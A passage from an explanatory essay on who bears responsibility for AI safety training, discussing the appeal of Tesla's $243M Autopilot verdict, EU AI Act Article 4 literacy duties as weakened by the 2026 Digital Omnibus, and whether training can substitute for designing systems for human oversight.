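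The judge upheld the Tesla verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia took Tesla's side in July, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Either effect is possible, and one crash can't show which is larger. In November 2026 Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

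### Who has to provide the training

If people need training to use a system safely, someone has to provide it. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act gives this duty to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them professionally. They have to consider the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The article doesn't require workers to train themselves. It also doesn't require companies to train their customers, so a rule like this wouldn't have covered McGee.

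The original duty applied from February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, weakened it.

| | Original Article 4 | Amended Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
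| Level that individuals must reach | "Sufficient", with no fixed standard | Companies don't have to guarantee any specific level |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must help companies, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Companies still have to consider people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the AI, and the people it affects. According to the amending law, strict obligations didn't suit every company and added to the burden, particularly on smaller ones. KI-Campus, a German platform for AI education, welcomed the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026) and stressed that the duty remained mandatory.

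The change is smaller than it might seem, because the original wording already asked only for a company's best efforts. But it shifts the focus from what staff know to what the company has done, so a company could now more easily defend a course that taught people very little. This matters because training can fail, as it seems to have done in Puppart and Aru's small experiment. A strict standard would have had drawbacks too, because an employer could have used a worker's certificate as proof that a later mistake was her fault.

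Training also can't replace good design. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems that aren't part of another product, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. For these systems, the duty to support training therefore applies before the duty to design for oversight, the reverse of the order safety engineers recommend. Other laws on safety and liability still apply.

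### Supporting people without blaming them

Advocates of bidirectional alignment can reply that helping people adapt is different from blaming them when they don't. The framework by Shen and colleagues also allows for people to push back, for example through regulation. People who understand a system are better able to reject its advice or demand a better product. If a hospital withheld training because the software ought to be better, its doctors and patients would be worse off until the software improved.

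This is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI literacy itself. It is less useful for deciding what a particular company may ask, because the framework doesn't specify when designers should fix a problem and when users should learn to live with it. The same training course can support either approach. If a nurse who took the course misses an error in an AI system's advice, her hospital can find and fix the causes, such as a confusing screen or too little time to check. Or it can cite her attendance and investigate no further. To make the second response harder, the hospital could ask the software's supplier to explain why it couldn't fix each fault that nurses have to watch for.
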